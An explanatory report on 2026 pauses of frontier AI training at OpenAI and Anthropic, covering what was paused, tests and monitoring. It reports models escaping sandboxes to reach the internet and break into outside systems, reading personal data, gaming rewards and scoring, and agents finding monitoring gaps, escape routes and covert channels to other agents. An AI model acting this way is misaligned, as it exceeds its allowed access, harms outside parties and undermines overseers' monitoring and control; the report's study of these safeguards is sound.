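# Pausing Frontier AI Training for Safety Tests: Costs, Timing and Rules

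## How frontier models are trained and what can be paused

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Its developer can test it for dangerous abilities or bad conduct at many points between the start of training and release to customers, and some of these tests are slow. Pausing means stopping or delaying part of the work until the results are in or better protections are in place. In 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both announced such delays, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that could impose them.

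In a hypothetical case, a company is ten weeks into a training run, the continuous process of training a model from its first step to its last saved version. Staff want to test whether the half-trained model can break into well-defended computer systems, which will take three weeks. The company can pause the run, which takes a very large number of chips off their main job. It can keep training during the test, but the results will then describe a version of the model that is three weeks old. Or it can finish the run and keep the model out of use until testing is done. Unless the company pauses the run, a model of unknown ability keeps running on its computers in the meantime.

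### From pretraining to release

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or tracking down a fact, and a grader scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes information, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In many tasks, the model uses tools, writing and running code or querying a search engine.

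The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company that built the model uses it, including for research on its next models. Public release follows, often to selected partners before everyone else. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats both as deployment, which it defines as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. It defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a model and fitting it with safeguards.

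In practice the stages overlap. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied a revision of the company's safety policy in April 2025, noted that OpenAI could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". In August 2026 the company was preparing a model named Astra for release while it held back larger RL runs for future versions of the same model. A rule requiring tests once training is finished therefore sets no obvious date for them.

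Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, make it technically possible to pause training. The training software saves one at intervals, normally with the other data it needs to continue from the same place. A company that halts a run loses only the computation since the last save. If the software saved every two hours, for example, the company would lose at most two hours of computation. Engineers can restart from the latest checkpoint, go back to an earlier one if they suspect something went wrong in between, or give a copy to testers.

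A checkpoint saves the model but not the computing environment it was training in, which may be the part that needs fixing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement dated 18 August, reports that a significant number of training and research jobs involving Astra were still waiting because engineers had not yet moved them to more strongly isolated computers.

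### Six meanings of "pause"

Companies and reporters use "pause" loosely, for at least six different decisions that interrupt different things. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to select partners first, slowing some releases or, in OpenAI's case, pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

The simplest way to pause training is to stop a run in progress. OpenAI did this in September 2026, after a model in training got around the limits on its network access. According to the company's account, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it halted the affected run and then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model without changing it.) The wording leaves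 it unclear whether training without tools also stopped. A pause can also halt evaluations, as this one did, and the company then gets no test results from the delay until it allows testing to resume.

Much other work usually continues during a pause. In its August statement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing at that point, along with other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pauses can also be very short. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in the same statement, the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm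 is false.

A company can instead postpone the start of a run. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Customers notice nothing at first because the delay does not change the availability of current Claude models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Technical employees are moving to safety and security projects, and engineers are setting up computing systems that better protect the weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*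 (30 November 2026). A postponement is the least disruptive training pause because it interrupts no run, but it is hard for an outsider to tell from an ordinary gap between two projects.

Even careful accounts do not clearly distinguish stopping from postponing. OpenAI's August statement called its largest RL run "planned". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had "restarted" a large run on 28 August. If this is the same run, it is unclear from the two texts whether it had begun before then. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied Anthropic's six-week delay to a model's public release and its use by employees, whereas Amodei himself applied it to the start of pretraining.

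A company can also continue some training while it suspends tool use by models in its research clusters, the large groups of computers on which it trains and studies models. OpenAI did this in July 2026, immediately after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It barred its most advanced models from any job on those clusters that let them run code or gave them a tool that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited and secure way of running code fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the remaining work job by job. Such a suspension does not affect training in which the model only reads and predicts data, but it severely disrupts RL, because so many RL tasks require the model to run code.

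A company can restrict internal deployment without pausing training, by limiting what its own staff may do with the trained model. Johnson quotes Amodei on one such case, in which Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". Staff can keep using older models, and testers can still use the new one. A waiting period is a form of this restriction in which, for a fixed time after training, nobody may use the new model to build more capable ones. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, while Johnson writes more tentatively that the company will "experiment with" a two-week delay.

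Withholding release affects only the last stage. Research, training and internal use can continue, and customers keep the models they already have. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. Another kind of pause may also delay release, a possibility that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) raised when OpenAI interrupted work on Astra in August.

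Finally, a company may abandon a model. OpenAI announced that it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour, as *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reported. OpenAI continued the rest of its programme, and by late October it was again training its most advanced models, this time without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

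All six decisions are far narrower than a halt to all AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends slowing down and, in the same paragraph, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the tests measure and when they block

Safety tests on frontier models come in two main kinds. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as developing a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation checks whether it behaves as intended and does only what its users and developers have authorised. OpenAI ran both on Astra in the summer of 2026 and describes the set-ups.

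The testers first measured capability with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol there too, and it found and used two unreported flaws. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it chained attacks together to escape the sandbox and run commands on the underlying machine. Based on these results, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level on its scale for cyber capability.

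The alignment tests gave the model something to gain by misbehaving. In one, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cyber evaluation, some of them impossible, and planted "honeypots", nearby security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, targeted these systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused the model permission for an action, and the testers watched whether it would end the task, look for a safer route, retry a similar command or try to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the refusal.

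The more dangerous model thus behaved better, so neither kind of test can replace the other. A working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, while a model that makes no attempts in a simulation shows only how it behaved in that simulation. OpenAI itself adds that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions.

Either kind of test can hold up training or not, depending on the company's rule for it. With a blocking test, training may not continue until the result is in. OpenAI treated its alignment checks this way in August, when it kept its largest RL run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller-scale training and evaluations. A parallel test runs on a checkpoint while training of the same model continues. Quick, automated tests are easy to repeat on successive checkpoints, and OpenAI's 2025 policy revision relied on a growing suite of them. It also kept slower,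 expert-led "deep dives" to make sure the automated tests measure the right things.

In the three-week case, a blocking test pauses the company's run for three weeks. A parallel test takes up some machines and staff but lets training continue, so its result describes an older checkpoint. If that checkpoint could already break into the systems, the current model very probably can too, because further training seldom removes a skill. If it failed, the current model may still succeed. Even a bad result on an alignment test may no longer hold, since RL can improve or worsen a model's conduct.

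### Why risk begins before release

Some safety tests may need to block training as well as release, because a model can now do harm during training. When training meant predicting text, withholding release was roughly enough protection. In RL with tools, the model acts on real computers thousands of times, and the training procedure rewards whatever gets a high score. On a hard task, that may mean getting past a security barrier. In OpenAI's September incident, a model with an offline search task could not find the answer in the stored pages, so it got out of the offline environment to ask a public chatbot for help.

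OpenAI ranks internal deployments and frontier RL runs as its highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. In its September post, OpenAI distinguishes two routes to serious cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. Withholding release prevents misuse by outside customers, but the model can still take unauthorised actions during development. Thieves can also copy the weights before release, as soon as they exist.

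One answer is to isolate the run and let it continue, but the company then needs good reason to believe the isolation will hold. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could also inform the decision whether to begin a training run. OpenAI's safety case for its September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, which invalidated the argument for continuing, and OpenAI stopped the run. When it looked harder at the services that still gave its models limited internet access, its testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, Business Standard reported in October.

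Company policies distinguish risk during development from risk after release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development, regardless of release plans. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared the policies of twelve companies. Eight had set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment. Anthropic was in both groups, but in February 2026 it rolled back its commitment to pause training, according to Axios.

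Regulators also have to choose which stage to restrict. According to Mathur's summary in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposal would let them block training, internal deployment or commercial release. Only a block on training interrupts the training run. A block on internal deployment keeps the company's own researchers from using the new model, and a block on release delays the product.

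## What companies paused in 2026 and what they found

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed two pauses each. Three of the four followed incidents in which models reached external computers without permission. Two of those incidents happened during safety tests, so pausing training would not have prevented them. Nearly everything outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies' accounts.

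| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | Main reported finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Break-in at Hugging Face; signs of critical cyber ability in Astra | Tool use on research clusters; RL on models meant for release; largest RL run | Two weeks for RL; until 28 August for the largest run | New security rules in place; more evidence of alignment | Monitoring had not covered all runs with tools |
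| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | RL and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Stronger containment | Unknown software flaws and ways out of isolated environments |
| Anthropic, summer | Models entered outside systems during cyber evaluations | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk RL environments | "Several weeks" for RL; no figure for evaluations | New monitors and isolation; manual review of some environments | Misconfigured sandboxes; reliance on one layer of defence |
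| Anthropic, November–January | No incident, according to Amodei | Start of pretraining for the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Higher security and alignment standards | Over 18,000 internal security issues, found over an unstated period |

### OpenAI, July and August

In July, OpenAI's models were attempting ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation that requires them to write working attacks. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had left off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. The models used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune reported that they also broke into the systems of four other services. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Testers often remove such safeguards to see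 everything a model can do, which leaves only the sandbox to contain it.

OpenAI found a second reason for caution on 7 August, when it determined from a capability evaluation that Astra might have critical cyber capability. It tightened the rules for all work on that model.

The ban on tool use in the research clusters came first. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September give no start date for the two-week RL pause or for the hold on the largest run. The hold ended on 28 August, but without a start date the full length of the delay is unknown. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the two weeks, although OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September. Other research and product work went on.

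Engineers used the pause to rebuild the research environment. They put jobs that run model-written code into stronger sandboxes, cut riskier jobs off from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. They moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it had focused on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, leaving some other training and inference with tools unmonitored. OpenAI says the new system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model generates at each step. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. By mid-August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools for models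 at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

The gap in monitoring is the clearest fault that OpenAI reported from these weeks. The company also red-teamed its own research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses, but neither post lists what it found. The evidence of alignment came mainly from tests on Astra, such as the "honeypot" simulations.

OpenAI never published a threshold for restarting. In August it wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. On 1 September it reported that the large run had restarted once new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how good the evidence had to be, or whether a worse result would have prolonged the hold. OpenAI referred to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave a figure only for monitoring, which adds roughly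 20% to the computation needed for the inference being monitored.

### OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October

The rebuilt environment failed 23 days after the large run restarted. A model in training used a configuration error to get out of its offline environment and sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The queries were harmless, such as "What is the capital of France". The new monitoring worked, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's August rules had given staff 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the activity.

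Press reports differ on the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. OpenAI's own statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. Only the later date fits the other evidence. OpenAI first reported the incident on 25 September, less than a week after discovering it, and said training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's "2" is probably a typo for "20".

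OpenAI's September announcement covered its most capable models but did not make clear whether training without tools had also stopped. In October the company said it had restarted RL training and internal inference, which suggests that pretraining had continued. At least one kind of tool use probably continued as well, because OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents ran on what OpenAI called its most cyber-capable models, so it must have exempted those models from the pause unless they fell below the cut-off.

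These agents found much more than the error that had caused the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as listing unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and mistakes in the configuration of its own services. Agents could use these to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and connect to the open web. They also found ways to exchange messages with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had kept the vulnerable services with limited internet access for routine functions such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard.

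One of the flaws affected many organisations besides OpenAI. It was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that popular web software uses, and it could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw.

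OpenAI also reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This narrow claim does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or easy routes whose use the monitors would detect. On 20 September the monitors detected the agents' activity, but the run continued for over two hours afterwards.

OpenAI had said in September that the pause would last until it had resolved the flaw in the sandbox. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, asked at the time whether the company would patch the flaw and restart quickly or look for the root cause. OpenAI did restart quickly, but first it searched well beyond the original error and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

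According to the October statement, OpenAI had already removed live internet access during training before this pause, though some headlines presented the ban as a result of it. The company had built an offline copy of part of the web for models to use, and the model escaped from this offline environment, the statement said. After the pause, OpenAI kept the ban and strengthened the barriers around the offline environment. It intends to restore access when better safeguards justify doing so, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that the company has not described those safeguards.

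The company did not say how much the 11 days cost, but it reserved "substantial compute" for continuous red-teaming and made the results part of the safety cases used to decide whether frontier training may proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before each move from research to internal deployment and from there to release. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow releases and says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

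### Anthropic's summer halt of evaluations and RL environments

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards, had gained access to real computer systems. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

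The prospectus Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public later described four cases of models entering outside systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026) reports that one early model, while attempting an impossible task, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and read an individual's personal data. These incidents had the same cause as the ones Anthropic reported in July, a partner's failure to switch off internet access, so at least some of them are probably the same, although the newspaper calls them previously undisclosed.

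Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them and receives scores, so a company can withdraw some environments and keep training on others. Anthropic did not state what share of its training the pause affected, but its remark that "the majority of RL has resumed" could mean that the pause was quite broad.

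During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The version for reinforcement learning needed changes because a model in training learns from whatever affects its score, so it could learn to evade the classifier. Engineers also moved high-risk cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments and had unreleased models try to break out, so that they could find and fix weaknesses.

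Staff searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations for earlier escapes. They found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. They also found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic concluded more broadly that it had relied on a single defence, the correct configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

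The company also examined why the models had kept going and gave two preliminary reasons. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing this. They were also willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. Anthropic accepts that its set-up contributed, since it had told Claude that there was no internet access when there was. It now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions about what the model should not do, because a statement about the environment may turn out to be false. It also asks them to confirm beforehand that a task is possible, since a model that cannot solve its task often looks for a way around it.

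Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had made such conduct more likely, so it trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating. That model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems in simulations, and it tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can produce dangerous conduct, but it does not establish what caused the summer incidents. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

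Anthropic's restart had the most concrete conditions of the four. External evaluations resumed once Anthropic had put the new practices in place for its testing partners, including checking the sandbox before every evaluation and monitoring each run in real time. Some high-risk RL environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Anthropic gave no cost for the pause, but an earlier security campaign, which began in April, gives some idea of what such work displaces. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

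### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had raised the security and alignment standards it wanted to meet first, and other research could continue in the meantime.

According to Mathur, who gives the fullest account of the work, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These staff are building more secure computing clusters, replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, and improving pretraining data. Before the company adopts a significant new training method, they also assess whether it would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

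The main reported finding is that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considers typical of AI-assisted searches across the industry. Without a breakdown by severity, it is hard to judge from the total how much danger the company removed. We also can't credit all of the fixes to the delay, because the security campaign had been running since April and Anthropic has not said when the search began.

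Anthropic may have disclosed the same delay in its prospectus, which appeared on 26 October, a month before Amodei's essay. Hindustan Times reported from the prospectus that the company had delayed pretraining of a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft. The stage, the kind of model and the main reason all match the essay, and its six-week delay is consistent with "more than a month". The timing is harder to reconcile, because the newspaper described the delay in October as something that had already happened, while Amodei gives a start date that moved from November to January. The prospectus may have described a postponement that Anthropic had decided on but not yet completed. Otherwise there were two delays, totalling more than ten weeks. A single delay is the simpler explanation, but neither account settles the matter.

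If there was only one delay, investors learned of it first, as a business risk. Anthropic warned them that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. A delay could significantly affect revenue because models less than six months old produced more than 80% of it in the previous quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it expects to lose from this delay. The company has raised its standards and named January as the month for restarting, but public accounts describe no test that would push the start later.

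### Which findings needed a pause

Pausing can free people and computers to look for faults, and it can keep a model from exploiting those faults until engineers fix them. The evidence from 2026 is stronger for the second benefit.

OpenAI's September halt produced the most serious findings, but the company could probably have made them without stopping. It now runs the same kind of red-teaming continuously during training. The pause mattered because the red-teaming agents were finding real routes to the internet, and a model being trained to score well might have found them too. Many of those routes had presumably been open for weeks before 20 September, so the pause prevented only part of the exposure.

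Anthropic's search through old transcripts did not depend on a pause either, because the records already existed. A pause matters more when moving jobs to stronger sandboxes. Engineers can build the new environment while the old one is running, but each job in the old one is exposed until they move it. OpenAI followed this logic in August, when it resumed work job by job.

Anthropic's freeze on its RL environments in April 2026, before any of the four pauses, is the best example of a stop that led directly to findings. By that spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them, and its staff could not keep up with the problems that automated reviews flagged. It froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating,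 and it readmitted them only once they were fixed. Anthropic describes this as a freeze on changes, which is much narrower than a halt to training.

Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Monitoring can also catch a problem while training continues. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in RL, was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and was earning a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, losing three days of training, and corrected the environments.

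None of the four pauses began because a scheduled test crossed a preset limit. OpenAI's August measures come closest, since its evaluations of Astra led to stricter controls, but the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident. This is a weakness in how the companies decided when to stop, because an incident can prompt a pause only if someone notices it. Anthropic began its July investigation because a competitor had disclosed a problem. Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

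### What outsiders have checked

The most detailed outside inspection of OpenAI's safeguards took place during the summer pause but did not examine the pause itself. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to review the system that monitors AI agents inside the company, as it stood on or before 21 July. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

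METR's reviewers found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another weakness could in principle have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents escape their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person running them. The reviewers also estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or on models that match or exceed it, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported.

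The reviewers' findings independently support OpenAI's admission that its monitoring had gaps before the summer, but they don't show that the gaps have closed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, although they have not verified the fixes. OpenAI wrote in November that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. If true, this would close much of the gap, but the reviewers examined the system before that expansion.

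The terms of access also limit what the public can learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Reviewers in some earlier evaluations were free to disclose that a company had made such cuts, but the nonprofits could not do so independently here. METR and Redwood expect more openness in future.

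A reader criticized METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face incident more harshly, in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The reader argued that nobody should call such work independent when OpenAI can redact it, restrict future access or end the arrangement. This describes the incentives fairly but does not show that OpenAI suppressed anything. The summary of the later review is unflattering to the company, but readers cannot know whether the published findings are the worst ones.

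There is even less evidence on whether the pauses happened as described. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. It disclosed the September halt five days after it began, and the 1 October restart more than three weeks after it happened. Anthropic announced its RL pause after most of the work had resumed. No outside organisation appears to have confirmed which runs stopped, for how long, or how the chips were used in the meantime. A company could describe an ordinary gap between runs as a safety pause, or stop one run and move its chips to another, and the public evidence would look much the same.

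Some of the results are easier to check than the pauses. Brotli's developers have published a record of the flaw that OpenAI reported and corrected versions of the software. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and those organisations can compare its account with their own records. Anthropic's prospectus is also stronger evidence than a blog post, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal liability. The evidence for the 18,000 security issues, the repairs to both companies' sandboxes and the improved conduct of their models still comes mainly from the companies themselves.

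To confirm a pause, someone outside the company would need the right to inspect records of which jobs ran on which chips during that period. In August, Anthropic was planning an independent review of its incidents with METR. Amodei reported that by the end of November the company had also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check whether a run had stopped, provided their terms let them see the job records and publish their findings.

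## How long safety tests take and how often they fall due

If training must pause for each round of safety tests, the total delay depends on how long each round takes and how many fall due before the run ends. An automated test can finish overnight. A round with an outside tester may take two or three weeks, and some kinds of testing go on for months.

### The steps in a round of tests

Testers begin by preparing the model to show its full ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, they use a version that almost never refuses, run it at its highest settings and connect it to the best available supporting software. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining needs more work, because it has learned only to continue text. An earlier Anthropic policy, which METR quotes, required this preparation to include at least some extra training to make the model follow instructions, use tools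 and refuse less. The other tests can't start until the prepared version is ready.

Automated tasks are the quickest because software sets and scores them, and many can run at once. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each would suggest a dangerous level of ability. Expert red-teaming is slower because specialists probe the model by hand and adapt their attacks to its answers. In a human trial, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who do not, sometimes in a biology laboratory. Recruiting volunteers and growing cultures take time, and adding chips does not speed them up. Outside testers may do any of this work with their own methods, but they depend on the developer for access to the model and for corrected versions of it.

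Staff then read the transcripts, look for broken tasks and report to whoever decides. At OpenAI, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group receives the automated results. It can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold, or first ask for a "deep dive" by experts and outside testers.

The minimum time for a round is the preparation time, plus the longest of the tests that run in parallel, plus the time for analysis and decision. If preparation takes 3 days, automated tasks 2, expert red-teaming 10, outside testing 14, and analysis and decision 4, the round takes 33 days when the steps run one after another. Running the three kinds of test in parallel shortens it to 3 + 14 + 4 = 21 days, and faster automated tasks would not shorten it further. Running an eight-week human trial alongside these tests would lengthen the round to 63 days.

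OpenAI waits for automated results before starting any deep dive, which can be faster or slower than this. On the same assumptions, a round takes 9 days if the model is clearly below every threshold, and 27 days if the panel asks for a deep dive and then needs another 4 days to decide. Waiting therefore saves time on average only if fewer than two-thirds of rounds need a deep dive. That is plausible for minor updates. For a frontier model that follows one already rated "Critical", the company would do better to start the expert work at once.

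### How long real tests have taken

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest timeline. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, 18 days after first getting access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

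In that time SecureBio ran five sets of knowledge questions, two sets of longer tasks for AI agents and a test of refusals, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. The most serious problem was the model's response to requests for help evading the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio found this within four days and reported it, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio spent much of the other two weeks waiting for updated versions and testing them, and a one-week deadline would have left no time to check the fix.

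SecureBio could work this quickly because it already had its questions and tasks. New tests can take far longer to build than to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network for models to attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median run took about 15 hours. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Building a test doesn't lengthen a pause if the test is ready beforehand, but a developer whose tests have become too easy must build harder ones during the pause or decide without them.

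Large red-teaming efforts can last longer than a training run. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company ran bug bounties, offering rewards to anyone who could get past its biological weapons filters, from 20 April to 11 September, nearly five months. Anthropic used the results to judge an automated red-teaming system, and in October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the bounty hunters' combined findings. If this holds for other safeguards, automated testing could replace a slow human step with a much faster one. So far the evidence is Anthropic's own comparison for one set of filters.

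The longest outside assessment under way at OpenAI covers the company's practices as well as its models. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. They will examine training checkpoints, training data and records of internal use to judge whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether anyone would detect it. Halting every training run for an assessment this long would be unreasonable.

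Outside testers have sometimes had much less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a forthcoming model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI has since relied more on automated tests, which explains part of the reduction. But automation speeds up only the tests that someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 testers were also working out what to look for.

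### What more runs buy

Testers spend some of their time repeating runs, because a model's behaviour varies and an alignment evaluation has to estimate how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean runs, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

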